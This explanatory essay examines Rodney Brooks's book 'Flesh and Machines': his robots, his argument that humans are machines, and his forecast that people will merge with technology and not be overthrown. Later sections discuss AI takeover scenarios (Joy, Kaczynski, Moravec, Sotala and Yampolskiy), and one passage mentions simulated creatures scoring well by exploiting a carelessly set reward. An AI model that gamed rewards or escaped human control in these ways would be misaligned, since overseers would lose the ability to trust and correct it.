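# Rodney Brooks's "We Are Machines" Thesis in Flesh and Machines

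## The book and the robots behind it

Rodney Brooks's *Flesh and Machines* (2002) is a book for general readers about the history of robots and how they may affect human life. Its central thesis is that human beings are machines, made of molecules that interact by rules and nothing else. Brooks predicted that robots would grow more lifelike until people credited some of them with real emotions. He also predicted that people would take so much technology into their bodies that there would be no separate humanity for robots to overthrow.

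The Australian-born Brooks then directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The laboratory had 230 people, according to *Flesh, robots and God*, a Salon interview from the month the book came out. He was also chairman and chief technical officer of iRobot, a robotics company with a staff of 120, according to the introductory note to his talk *Beyond Computation*. A wider public knew him from *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, a 1997 Errol Morris documentary named after one of his papers.

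The book has ten chapters. Most of the early ones describe robots, many of them from Brooks's own laboratory, and attempts to bring them into the home. Chapters 7 and 8, "We Are Special" and "We Are Not Special", contain the argument about human beings, and the last two, "Them and Us" and "Us as Them", discuss the future of humans and robots. Brooks thought household robots would be practical in twenty years or less, as Beliefnet's *robots r us* (2002) reported. Sooner than that, he expected people in poor countries to steer robots in rich ones over the internet, supplying the perception and judgment that the machines lacked. He also admitted that the robot lawnmower he bought wandered in zigzags, missed tufts of grass and ran out of battery.

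Reviewers mostly enjoyed the robots but had more trouble with the predictions. Kirkus Reviews called *Flesh and Machines* intelligent and mostly accessible, while Publishers Weekly complained that it occasionally turned into an advertisement for iRobot. In his Times Higher Education review, *Now monkeys control robots* (2002), the cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick thought the book recorded work at MIT well but was a poor guide to work on implants elsewhere. Johnson (2003), in *More machine than flesh*, made the sharpest complaint, that the plan for remote labor was remarkably uninformed about working conditions in the countries that would supply it.

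### Genghis

To explain what sort of machine he thought his readers were, Brooks pointed to Genghis, a six-legged robot his group built in 1988. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes the full design. The robot was about 35 centimeters long and weighed a kilogram. Each leg had two motors, one to swing it forward and back and one to raise and lower it. Four small processors did all the computing, with about one kilobyte of working memory in total.

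The control system consisted of 57 tiny programs running in parallel. Each was a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and switches between them in response to events. Brooks gave each one timers and registers that could store a number. The programs communicated only by sending short messages along fixed connections. A new program could block or replace an older one's messages, so Brooks could add a behavior without altering anything he had already built. He named this layered design the subsumption architecture.

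Thirty-two of the programs were enough for simple walking. Every leg had five of its own:

- Two held the leg's motors at set positions, which by itself allowed the robot to stand.
- One noticed whenever the leg was off the ground and pushed it down.
- One noticed whenever the leg was raised and swung it forward.
- One lifted the leg on receiving a trigger.

That makes thirty for the six legs. Of the two remaining programs, one added up the forward swing of all six legs and sent corrections to bring the total back to zero. So when a raised leg swung forward, the legs on the ground pushed backward and the body moved ahead. The other program sent the triggers that lifted the legs. It could lift three legs at once every 1.2 seconds, which gives the alternating tripod gait of insects, or a different leg every 0.4 seconds, which gives a ripple from back to front.

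In this form the robot walked, but it pitched and rolled badly over obstacles. Some of the remaining 25 programs reduced this by easing a leg off when the force on it grew too high. On a test course with a single five-centimeter obstacle, they cut the variation in the robot's pitch by about a third, and two further programs brought the reduction to nearly half. Others read a pair of whiskers or raised a leg higher after it met resistance. With the last layers, which used infrared sensors, Genghis would sit still until somebody came near and then follow a slowly walking person.

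Genghis had no map of the room and no central store where its sensor readings came together. Older robots, by contrast, computed a detailed model of their surroundings, moved a few inches, and computed it again. Peter Wayner (2002), in a review also titled *Flesh and Machines*, noted that Brooks half mocks this routine in the book. The messages that passed between Genghis's programs did not refer to the task, and the circuits driving its legs had only the most indirect information about the person it was following.

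Brooks concluded from this that coherent behavior can arise from many small, independent behaviors, and that the higher levels need no special structure. The book extends this conclusion to people. Brooks wrote that a human being is much like Genghis, "somewhat more complex in quantity but not in quality". He thought even consciousness might be another case of simple, mindless activities coupled together. The robot can walk without any part of it understanding walking, so perhaps a brain can think without any part of it containing a special ingredient.

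Genghis is convincing evidence that something can walk without a model of the world, but much weaker evidence about minds. Even its walking had some central direction, since one program set the order in which the legs rose. The "evolution" in the paper's title refers to layers that engineers designed and added by hand. Wayner reported the standard criticism of the approach, which holds that a few dozen such programs make a decent cockroach but larger collections become unmanageable. It is awkward for Brooks that the robot he called his most satisfying was among his first. He partly conceded the point, because he suspected that all existing robots lacked some undiscovered mathematical principle of living things, which he nicknamed "the juice".

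### Kismet, Cog and a hungry doll

In 1993 Brooks's laboratory began work on Cog, a robot with a humanlike torso, an arm and cameras for eyes. Cog's eyes would jump toward a sound, and its head would then turn to bring the eyes back to the middle of their range. Cog had very little else inside it at that stage, yet people felt a human presence. Brooks said in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* that he had not quite expected this.

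Kismet, which Brooks's student Cynthia Breazeal built, took the idea further. It had large eyes, drooping eyelids and floppy ears, and it had drives, that is, internal quantities that rise until some particular experience brings them down. One of these was "loneliness". Brooks explained its workings in some detail:

1. Only the detection of a human face satisfies the drive, so the level climbs while Kismet has no face in view.
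2. As the level climbs, the vision system begins to rate skin color as more interesting than the bright colors of toys.
3. The eyes therefore become more likely to jump to something skin-colored. In the laboratory this is usually a face, because hands are the only rival and they look smaller.
4. If no face turns up, the rising level pushes Kismet's emotional state away from happiness. A small annoyance, such as an object moving close to its face, is now more likely to tip it into fear or anger.
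5. Kismet's expression and voice display that state. In the end it will refuse to look at a toy even when there is nothing else to see.

In a Cornell University lecture reported in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Brooks Forecasts Future of Robotic Technology* (2005), Brooks described Kismet's "emotional state" as a position in a three-dimensional space. That position affected how the robot reacted to objects and which face it showed. Brooks also described a video in which Breazeal and Kismet appeared to take turns moving an eraser. On reflection, he said, Breazeal "was doing all the work", because her cues prompted the robot to move. Brooks found it suggestive that mothers do much the same for infants. But Breazeal's role also means that much of Kismet's apparent social skill came from the person interacting with it.

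The book's best-known stories are about such people. Sherry Turkle, a professor who studied how children decide what is alive and who had long been skeptical of artificial intelligence, visited the laboratory in Cog's early days. When Cog's head turned to follow her, she was embarrassed that this pleased her. She then noticed that she was competing with another visitor for the robot's attention. She later wrote that, despite her doubts, she "had behaved as though in the presence of another being."

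The other story concerns My Real Baby, a doll that iRobot developed and that sold for about $100. To find faults in the prototypes, staff took turns minding one for an hour. Jim Lynch, the engineer responsible for the doll's electronics, had just got one back and left it on his desk when its hunger level rose. It began to ask for its bottle, grew more insistent and started to cry. Lynch searched his office, went out to the common area to ask whether anyone had a bottle, and found one. He was hurrying back when he realized he was fetching a bottle for a doll he could have switched off.

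These stories are anecdotes, not experiments. Brooks doesn't say how many visitors did not respond to Cog, and he offers no comparison with a doll that cried at random. Lynch had spent months on the product and had good reason to be delighted with it. Turkle is a better witness because she arrived as a critic, but she is only one person. Still, both stories illustrate how little it takes to set off a social response in an adult who knows better. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, swore that it recognized their faces, but Beliefnet pointed out that Sony had given it no way to do so.

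Brooks wrote that nobody at iRobot believed the doll's emotions were real. People eventually grow bored with Kismet, and some begin to treat it with disdain. He left open whether a robot could have emotions of its own or could only trigger responses that we evolved to have toward other living creatures. The anecdotes cannot settle this question, so the book needs a separate argument about what people are.

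### The quarrel the book joined

By 2002 there was a public debate about whether machines would surpass people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, held one of the starkest positions. In his December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robot brains to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, and he thought robots would eventually succeed humanity altogether. Brooks had known Moravec since Stanford and considered him a great influence, but did not accept that robots would succeed humanity. In the book, he described Moravec as "brilliant, innovative, and nuts," a description Bortz (2002) quoted in *Intelligence*.

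The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted an earlier date and a better outcome. In Time's *The Virtual Thomas Edison*, he forecast machines that would equal or exceed human intelligence within three decades, and elsewhere he looked forward to people gaining near immortality by fusing with their technology. He and Brooks both thought computers would match the brain's processing power in about twenty years, but Brooks objected that Kurzweil had not explained where the software would come from. Kurzweil (2002) replied in *Review of Flesh and Machines* that engineers would develop it by working out how the brain operates.

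A conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 alarmed Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay that *Wired* published in April 2000, Joy warned that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines shared a dangerous ability to copy themselves. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that a robot species would be only a small step further. The essay also reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose crimes Joy condemned but whose reasoning he could not dismiss. In that passage, people come to depend on machines without the machines seizing power. They let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until turning the machines off would amount to suicide.

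Brooks pictured a different danger. When he wrote about machines overwhelming mankind, he attributed the prediction to Hollywood. When Salon's interviewer brought up *Westworld*, a film in which a robot gunslinger at an amusement park starts killing people, Brooks answered that nobody was going to build a super-intelligent robot like that from scratch. That may well be a good answer to the *Westworld* scenario, but it is a much weaker answer to Kaczynski's, in which the change is gradual and people agree to each step.

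The book makes three claims that bear on this quarrel. The first is that humans are machines through and through, so nothing in principle prevents a machine of silicon and steel from having genuine emotions and consciousness. The second is that robots will become lifelike enough for people to empathize with them and in time, perhaps, to grant some of them rights. The third is that people will merge with their technology and stay ahead of any robot that has no human part. Brooks (2000) had already given this third claim, in *People are Morphing into Machines*, as the reason a robot takeover "will never happen". The first claim does not by itself rule out a takeover. Moravec also believed that machines could equal the human mind, and he expected them to replace us.

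## The argument that humans are machines

Much of Brooks's case that people are machines depends on how he defines "machine". He means a collection of components that interact by rules, with no component beyond what mathematics, physics and chemistry can explain. It needs neither a designer nor a purpose. He knew that many readers would accept this as a description of themselves but still object to the word "machine". He used it anyway, "to perhaps brutalize the reader a little".

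With that definition in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human being consists of molecules and nothing else, and those molecules interact by rules that derive from physics and chemistry.
2. Anything that consists only of parts interacting by such rules is a machine.
3. Human beings are therefore machines.
4. Human beings have emotions and are conscious.
5. Being a machine therefore does not prevent something from having emotions or being conscious.
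6. A machine of silicon and steel could therefore, in principle, have both.

Brooks's evidence for the opening premise is the success of molecular biology. Biologists can estimate how likely each kind of reaction in a cell is, and from that they can say whether the cell will grow or work as a neuron. Brooks did not claim that anyone could predict everything a person, or even a single cell, will do, because a cell's molecules can react in hundreds or thousands of ways and nobody can know which ones will meet. In *Computation as the Ultimate Metaphor*, Brooks (2008) added that biologists never need a soul to explain how one molecule docks with another. This leaves very little for a soul to do, though it doesn't prove that there isn't one.

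Someone who already thinks people are wholly physical will accept the argument through step 5, but step 6 does not follow. Diamonds are made of atoms and can scratch glass, so being made of atoms does not prevent a thing from scratching glass. But butter is also made of atoms, and it cannot scratch glass. Brooks has answered the objection that a robot cannot feel because it is a machine, but it might still be unable to feel because it is made of the wrong material.

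### From flesh to silicon

Brooks tried to close this gap with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers built a copy of an existing person out of identical matter. If people are machines, Brooks argued, the copy would have emotions and surely be conscious. But the copy need not be exact, because every new baby differs from everyone before it and still grows up to think and feel. So the engineers could change the copy a little and still have something we would all call human. With more changes, they might end up with something made of silicon and steel that was "functionally the same as a human".

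A series of small steps can lead to a false conclusion even if each step seems harmless. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to matter, yet removing the grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Brooks's argument requires every change, including the change of material, to leave emotion and consciousness intact, and a skeptic denies this. The babies don't support his argument here, since they all have the same chemistry.

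The argument depends mostly on the word "functionally". If having an emotion consists in what a system does, then whatever preserves the function preserves the emotion. Philosophers call this view functionalism. Brooks came close to it when he pointed out that nobody thinks airplanes only simulate flying, even though they don't flap their wings or burn sugar in muscles. He asked whether "emotion" is a word like "flying" or whether there is something deeper in it, but he didn't answer the question.

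David Chalmers, a philosopher whom Brooks counted among his opponents, had already given a better argument for the last step. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job. The chips would send the same signals, so the person would go on behaving normally and sincerely reporting bright colors and sharp pains. If the person's experience were fading, they would be badly wrong about it while remaining rational. Chalmers found that so implausible that he concluded the silicon version would be conscious. His argument rests on an intuition and assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does, but it still gives a reason to think that consciousness survives the change of material.

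### Talbott's objection

"We are machines" can mean either the weak claim that people are wholly physical or the strong claim that they differ from Genghis only in quantity. The numbered argument supports only the weak claim, but Brooks moved from one to the other within a paragraph.

Stephen Talbott (2003), in *The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks*, objected that the book asserts that humans are machines without showing it. Brooks wrote of molecular interactions that "that is all there is", and Talbott asked what "that" referred to. He argued that physicists have given up mechanical models of matter, that the quantum level is the one place where you certainly cannot find a machine, and that nobody knows whether it is the bottom level. If Brooks preferred to stop higher up, at molecules, he needed to justify stopping there and not at the living organism or at consciousness. Talbott added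 that biology's old puzzles reappear among the molecules, because a cell resists decay through its chemistry as a whole, in which every part, including the DNA, is both cause and effect.

Brooks could answer most of these objections. Under his definition, a machine must follow rules but need not have cogs, and the laws of quantum mechanics are rules, even though they give probabilities. The molecular level is not an arbitrary choice, because doctors can intervene there. For example, an anesthetic removes consciousness by acting on molecules in the brain. Machines can also have parts that affect each other in loops, as thermostats do.

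Whether physics covers everything in a person depends on what "physics" means. The claim may be false of the physics of 2002, which was incomplete, but almost nothing could refute it if "physics" means whatever physicists eventually discover. Brooks leaned toward the second, safer meaning. He allowed that living things might depend on unknown physics and thought that a broad enough use of the word "must surely cover" it.

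Against the strong claim, Talbott's complaint is fair, because Brooks's only evidence for it is Genghis.

### Specialness and its defenders

Brooks thought the resistance to his view had a long history. People once believed that the Earth was the center of the universe, until Copernicus and Galileo showed otherwise. They also believed that God had created them apart from the animals, until Darwin showed that humans and monkeys were related. Genetics further weakened the idea that humans were special when, in 2001, the genome projects put the human total at about 35,000 genes, less than twice a fruit fly's. Brooks saw computers as the third great challenge to what he called specialness, the belief that humans differ in kind from everything else. Emotions were the last remaining basis for that belief. After losing to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov took some comfort in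 the fact that the computer had not enjoyed winning.

Kurzweil replied that the challenge itself makes humans special, because no other species has faced a competitor of its own making. A more serious difficulty is that the history does not establish who is right this time. Astronomers used observations to show that the Earth is not at the center, and Darwin relied on evidence from living things and fossils, so the claim that humans are machines needs its own evidence too.

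The record of failed predictions about computers is more useful to Brooks. By his account, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that no machine would beat him at chess, and lost to one in 1967. Dreyfus then said that no program would beat a nationally ranked player, and later that none would beat the world champion. These failures are a good reason to distrust people who say what machines will never do. They are weaker evidence about what machines can feel, since Deep Blue beat the world champion without anyone supposing that it felt anything.

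The physicist Roger Penrose was one of three critics Brooks singled out for longer replies. Penrose began from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms for mathematics leaves some truths unprovable. A computer works within its axioms, so there are truths it cannot prove. Penrose concluded that mathematicians are not computers, and he looked for the difference in quantum effects inside microtubules, tiny tubes in cells. Brooks answered that mathematicians may well have the same limits, and that Penrose had no data. Kurzweil pointed out that engineers could build quantum effects into machines too. Microtubules are also physical, so the brain Penrose described would still be a machine in Brooks's sense.

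Chalmers had suggested that consciousness might rest on a fundamental property that physics has not recognized, as basic as the spin of a particle. Brooks objected that this, too, was new stuff without data. He also mistakenly called Chalmers a materialist; *The Conscious Mind* argues at length against materialism. Chalmers rejects Brooks's opening premise, but he does not deny that silicon could be conscious.

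The philosopher John Searle thought that brains were machines that produced consciousness, but he found it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate what neurons do. In his best-known argument, he imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering questions written in Chinese. His answers are good, yet he understands no Chinese, and he concludes that no computer understands it merely by running a program. Brooks replied that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either, so the understanding could belong to the whole system. He also noted that a man with a rule book would be billions of times slower than a brain, which makes our intuitions about the room unreliable.

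Searle had already answered the reply that the whole system understands Chinese. He said that if he memorized the rules, the whole system would be inside his head, and he still would not understand Chinese. Brooks did not address this answer, but he did concede that understanding might need "some mechanism beyond just a set of rules", which grants a good part of Searle's argument.

Brooks believed that fear lay behind all these arguments. He thought Searle was afraid to give up being special, as was Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and was appalled when people confided in it. Talbott observed that Brooks quoted one sentence of Weizenbaum's and ignored the arguments in his book. He then speculated about Brooks's motives in turn, using Carl Jung to suggest that people who call everyone a mere machine are compensating for something they have lost in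 themselves. Talbott admitted to some mischief here, but he had a fair point, since a frightened person can have a sound argument and a man who builds robots for a living has motives too. Brooks granted that he had cherished beliefs of his own, which should have made him warier of attributing his opponents' arguments to fear.

### The juice

Brooks mocked Penrose and Chalmers for inventing new stuff, but then proposed some himself and cheerfully admitted that he had no data either. He was troubled that work on both robots and artificial life, the field that models living things in software, had stalled.

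He gave two examples. In the early 1990s the biologist Tom Ray put one self-copying program into a simulated computer and let random errors creep into the copies. Parasites less than half the size of the original soon evolved that got larger programs to copy them, and these parasites later acquired parasites of their own. Yet years of further work, some of it on thousands of linked computers, produced nothing much more interesting. Karl Sims later evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of blocks that could swim and fight over a green block. When Sims rewarded movement carelessly, some grew very tall and scored well by falling over. That work had not advanced much in five years either.

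Brooks considered four explanations:

- Researchers had a few parameters wrong. Perhaps neural networks, for instance, would work better with five layers of artificial neurons than with the usual three.
- The systems or their surroundings were too simple, and more would happen above some threshold of complexity.
- The computers were not powerful enough.
- Researchers were missing something about living things.

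He bet on the last of these, the juice, and stressed that it would require no new physics. He imagined programmers who simulate falling objects without knowing about mass. The objects fall correctly, because mass does not affect how they fall, but their collisions will always be wrong, however much the programmers adjust the numbers or add computing power.

This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim about Genghis. If living things work by a principle that robots lack, then adding more of what Genghis has will not produce a person, just as more computing power will not produce mass. Brooks might say that living things and robots both consist of parts that obey rules, and that he meant only this by "quality", but that would reduce the strong claim to the weak one.

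Part of the bet can now be judged. Brooks expected that a juice for perception would let computers separate objects from their background and recognize them in general. He told Salon that vision systems could not tell a cup from a telephone, and that the field needed "two or three young Einsteins". In 2012 a neural network with eight layers won by a wide margin in ImageNet, a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Within a few years the winning networks had more than a hundred layers. Researchers contributed some new techniques, but the basic method was decades old, and much of the gain came from more layers, more pictures and more computing power. The progress in vision therefore supports the explanations Brooks thought unlikely.

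By 2014 Brooks accepted that machines could recognize a cat. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he argued that they still had no idea of "catness", or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. Language models can now produce explanations of that difference. People dispute whether the models understand what they write, but Brooks had begun to revise his claims about what machines couldn't do, much as Dreyfus did.

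The rest of the bet is still open. Brooks allowed that there might be separate juices for evolution, cognition and consciousness, and recognizing cups has no bearing on why living things are so robust. He also thought people might not find the answer. He described a patient, JT, who after a brain hemorrhage could tell colors apart and use color words correctly but could not reliably match the words to the colors, and never relearned how. Brooks thought everyone might have gaps like this and be unable to notice them.

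### Machines and computers

In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks argued that people are machines, but he allowed that they might be more than conventional computers, without taking a position. A few months later, in the talk *Beyond Computation*, he suggested that "maybe there's more to us than computation". Earlier generations had compared the brain to a steam engine and then to a telephone exchange, and he suspected that the computer was only the latest such comparison.

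Brooks's doubts about the comparison grew. In 2008 he recalled that he had at first "gleefully embraced" it, but he now likened it to saying that Pluto computes its orbit, when Newton's mechanics describes the motion far more simply. In *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, Brooks (2019) called himself a "materialist reductionist" and returned to the 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. He agreed with its conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, but objected to the next step, from any machine to a programmed calculator.

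His best example was a flatworm with about 2,000 neurons. Experimenters removed the brain from one worm and put it into another back to front. The second worm walked backward for a while and then recovered. When they put the brain in at other orientations, some behaviors never returned. Brooks thought this looked more like growth and adaptation than computing. He also cited researchers who had studied an old microprocessor as if it were a brain, disabling its transistors one by one. They found 98 that were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for other games, but learned nothing useful from this about how the chip worked.

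Chalmers, who was in the audience, replied that computation is "a broad church" that includes parallel, continuous and adaptive kinds, so Brooks should look for the right kind of computation rather than a replacement. The psychologist Alison Gopnik added that thinking in computational terms was still the best way to predict what a four-year-old would do. Brooks acknowledged that he had no worked-out alternative, which makes it difficult to tell whether he was rejecting computation or only a narrow picture of it. He did not soften his position, though, and wrote in *cognition without computation* (Brooks, 2021) that human cognition "might have nothing whatsoever to do with computation".

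Given this distinction, even if the original argument shows that some machine of silicon and steel could have feelings, it does not show that a computer could have them by running the right program.

### How to treat a machine

Brooks wrote that when he forced himself, he could see his children as machines, bags of skin full of biomolecules. But he did not treat them that way. He loved them unconditionally, and he compared himself to a religious scientist who holds two inconsistent sets of beliefs. On his own argument, though, his two views of his children are consistent, because if machines can have emotions and be conscious, they can be suitable things to love. The views conflict only if "machine" has its ordinary meaning instead of the one Brooks gave it.

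He expected people to make the same leap with robots, crediting them first with emotions and then with free will and rights. He compared this to overcoming racism. According to Salon, he thought questions of personhood would begin to come up within the century. Counterbalance reports a much bolder forecast for emotions in the book, that we would share the planet with robots that had love and pride by about 2020. In that year, no robot was generally accepted as having either.

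Brooks based his view of how we would treat robots on how we treat animals. People give chimpanzees nearly human respect, dogs a good deal, and insects none, roughly according to how closely each animal resembles us. Nobody worries about making a refrigerator work all day, so Brooks thought that most robots could serve us without moral difficulty. He was concerned about the robots we gave emotions to and grew fond of, and warned, "We had better be careful just what we build". But resemblance is a poor test of feeling, because it could lead people to pity a doll that feels nothing or neglect a strange-looking machine that suffers. Brooks also thought that if a robot earnestly told us it was conscious, we would have to take its word. That was easier to accept before chatbots learned from human writing, which is full of people describing their experiences.

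Attachment to machines has spread fastest through chatbots, which have no face or body. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries they tended to rate the companionship as middling. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, although the researchers could not say whether loneliness was the cause or the result. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that among American adults who use AI for social and emotional purposes, 31% consider their chatbot a friend and another 15% call the relationship "more complicated" than that. These figures fit Brooks's expectation that people would warm to machines, but they are not evidence that people have begun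 to credit machines with real feelings. A person can enjoy a chatbot's company, as Lynch enjoyed the doll's, without believing that it feels anything.

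## Why Brooks expected people to merge with robots and not be overthrown by them

If people are machines, then machines can think, plan and want things, because people do. The claim does not imply that the human brain is the best machine of its kind, and Brooks did not think it was. In *Flesh and Machines*, he listed jobs that computers already did better than trained experts, such as symbolic algebra, circuit layout and the scheduling of complex tasks. When Salon's interviewer asked whether robots might want to survive and be able to reproduce, Brooks said that nobody knew how to build such a machine, but he saw no reason it shouldn't be possible.

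Because Brooks held that people are machines, he could not answer fears of a takeover as a believer in souls can, by saying that no machine will ever have a will of its own and so none will rebel. KDnuggets' 2002 digest of a Boston Globe article on the book was headlined *Rodney Brooks predicts that robots will overcome humans soon*, which is nearly the opposite of his view.

Brooks thought robots would not overthrow people, because people would keep up with them by merging with technology and would build them gradually enough to stay in control. These two arguments do not follow from his claim that people are machines.

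### The merger argument

Reporters always asked Brooks whether smart robots would decide that people were useless and take over. In his essay of 2000, Brooks answered that by then "there won't be any us" for the robots to take over from. His reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People will take more and more technology into their bodies, and in the end nearly everyone will do it.
2. People with such technology will stay level with pure robots, the kind with no human part, or ahead of them.
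3. There will therefore be no separate, weaker humanity for robots to displace.

Brooks supported the first premise with technology that was already in use or being tested. Thousands of people had cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals and send them directly to the nerve of the inner ear. Trials of retinal chips had begun. At his laboratory, Brooks saw a colleague who had lost both legs step out of an elevator on prototype robotic legs with exposed batteries and wiring. He expected a few decades of moral conflict over such technology. Some cultures would resist longer than others, as Japan had with organ transplants, but he thought human nature would lead to wide adoption.

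The book covers biological changes to people as well as electronic ones. A Stanford web page titled *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control* reproduces the main passage, in which Brooks predicted that people would learn to redesign their own bodies as they now redesign machines. He saw no need to worry about "mere robots", because "we will be taking over from ourselves". According to Quional, in *Book Review*, the book's closing message is that the distinction between us and robots will disappear.

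The essay and the book differ slightly on the second premise. In the essay, the robot-people are a step ahead of the pure robots, but in the book their abilities only match those of any robot. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), pointed out that such systems could be dangerous without being much cleverer than people, because they could copy themselves quickly and coordinate well. Matching the robots' abilities may therefore not be enough, since modified people could each equal a robot and still be a small minority.

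### The implants people actually have

Brooks made several forecasts about implants, and most of their dates have passed. In 2000 he wrote that "fairly soon" examiners might have to stop children from switching on their internet implants during the SAT, the American college entrance test, and that not long afterwards an implant might be practically compulsory for anyone who wanted a chance at a new internet version of the test. In *How will computation and communication change our everyday lives, again?*, Brooks (2002) imagined a world about twenty years later in which "we all have direct wireless connections" to the internet.

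Brooks explained the wish behind these forecasts in *Toward a Brain-Internet Link* (MIT Technology Review, 2003). While brushing his teeth, he could not remember who sang "La Bamba". He wanted the name Ritchie Valens to pop into his head, rather than to see a web page in his mind. He thought ordinary people might be comfortable with such implants by 2020. He also predicted that by 2010 visual implants would help blind people as much as cochlear implants then helped deaf people.

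Brooks gave a sensible account of how people would merge with robots. He expected medical use to fund the early devices, because sick and injured people needed them, and healthy people to want them afterward. A way to type by thought would probably come first, and a way to send signals from the network into the brain would come later.

The medical half of Brooks's prediction has gone fairly well. The number of cochlear implants grew from tens of thousands in 2002 to more than a million by 2022. Brain implants have let paralyzed people move cursors and robotic arms. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis reported that a brain implant had enabled a man with motor neuron disease to speak through a computer, with about 97% of his words correct. Visual implants have progressed more slowly. The maker of the best-known retinal implant stopped producing it in 2019. In a trial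 of a newer chip reported in 2025, many patients with advanced macular degeneration could read letters again.

The other half has not happened. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, said in September 2025 that twelve people had its brain implant, all with severe disabilities. The devices mostly carry signals out of the brain. Those that send signals in can restore some hearing, sight or touch, but none can put a singer's name into someone's memory. Students taking the SAT in 2026 are not checked for implants. Signals from a human brain were already moving a computer mouse when Brooks wrote, so his defenders cannot say that the technology had barely started. Warwick complained in his Times Higher Education review that the book all but ignored this work, done by Philip Kennedy at Emory University.

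In *Brain Implants* (1999), Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, described a young man who told him after a talk that he wanted an implant to move information in and out of his head. Dertouzos thought it was a lousy idea. He wrote that people might have plastic surgery for silly reasons but would think twice about tampering with their brains. Brooks's favorite comparison was laser eye surgery at the mall, which takes minutes and does not require opening the skull.

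A healthy person also has little to gain from an implant. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the body, which they read with their eyes and control with their hands. The smartphone has borne this out. People rely on their phones to remember things and find their way, so someone sympathetic to Brooks might say, with some justification, that they have already merged with machines without surgery. But Brooks promised that people would be a step ahead of their machines, and a phone does not put its owner ahead of the software running on it, because the abilities still belong to the phone.

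### Keeping pace

Brooks accepted in the book that computers become about twice as fast every two years, or roughly a thousand times faster in twenty years. Even if everyone got an implant, their neurons would not speed up. Sotala and Yampolskiy made this point about any enhancement that leaves the brain partly biological, because the slow part limits the whole. They also reported that even Kurzweil, who favors merging, thought connecting brains to computers would keep people level with AI for only a couple of additional decades.

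Some of the best evidence against the second premise comes from Brooks himself. In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) contrasted software, for which web companies release new features almost hourly because it costs them next to nothing, with hardware, which stays in use for decades. Factories still use a type of controller that dates from 1968, and the US Air Force expects to keep flying bombers built in the early 1960s until at least 2040. Brooks gave this as a reason to expect AI to spread slowly. But the leading AI systems of 2026 are software, while an implant is hardware that a surgeon has to put into someone's head.

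An implant, like a promising drug, also has to go through trials on living bodies, which take time. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, which disputes Kurzweil's more recent predictions, jokes that there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes", since plants take time to grow however fast farmers exchange information. The genetic redesign that Brooks described in the book would be even slower if it began with embryos, because a modified child would take some twenty years to grow up.

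Patients with implants can benefit from better software without another operation, because an ordinary computer does much of the work of interpreting the brain's signals. But this speeds up only the part of the person that was already a machine in the ordinary sense.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, doubted that upgrading people was the easy route. In an analogy that Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat, he said it is much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy. Sotala and Yampolskiy offer a counterexample: a person who knows no architecture but wants a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one. That is a good argument for uploading, which means copying a whole brain into a computer, but a weak one for implants. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered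 uploading the most promising form of human enhancement, but Brooks told Salon that it might not be possible for the next three or four hundred years.

Merging still has serious supporters. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines by 2045, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of Neuralink, has described symbiosis with AI as the company's long-term aim. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted merging among the more promising medium-term options, but their hope was more modest than Brooks's. They thought enhanced people might keep unsafe systems under control until somebody built safe ones. This requires only a temporary lead and a fairly small number of enhanced people, so it is easier to defend than the claim that a takeover will never happen. But the enhancement would still have to arrive before the AI does, and AI is currently far ahead.

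### Taking over from ourselves

Brooks's conclusion also requires that almost nobody be left out, but his own SAT example suggests that some people would be. Once a good score practically requires an implant, families who refuse it or cannot afford it fall behind. He also expected whole cultures to adopt the technology at different speeds. For at least several decades, then, there would still be an "us" for the robots to take over from, and unmodified people would have to worry about modified people as well. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite writers who feared that human genetic engineering would end in a war between the two groups.

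It is also unclear whether the human part of a merged person would stay in charge. If an implant gave advice on every decision, and that advice was nearly always better than its owner's own judgment, the owner could still overrule it but would have less and less reason to. This resembles the gradual dependence in the Kaczynski passage that troubled Bill Joy, except that it would happen within one person. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought the biological part of such a hybrid would be so small compared with the electronic part that the result would hardly differ from a pure AI.

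Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the outcome would depend on the design. An extension that works on the same principles as the brain and grows into it slowly might leave a person's values much as they were, while a program very unlike a brain might change them. They also describe a bleak possibility that Bostrom raised, in which people replace their mental skills one after another with nonconscious modules until they no longer experience anything. People who did this might outcompete those who refused.

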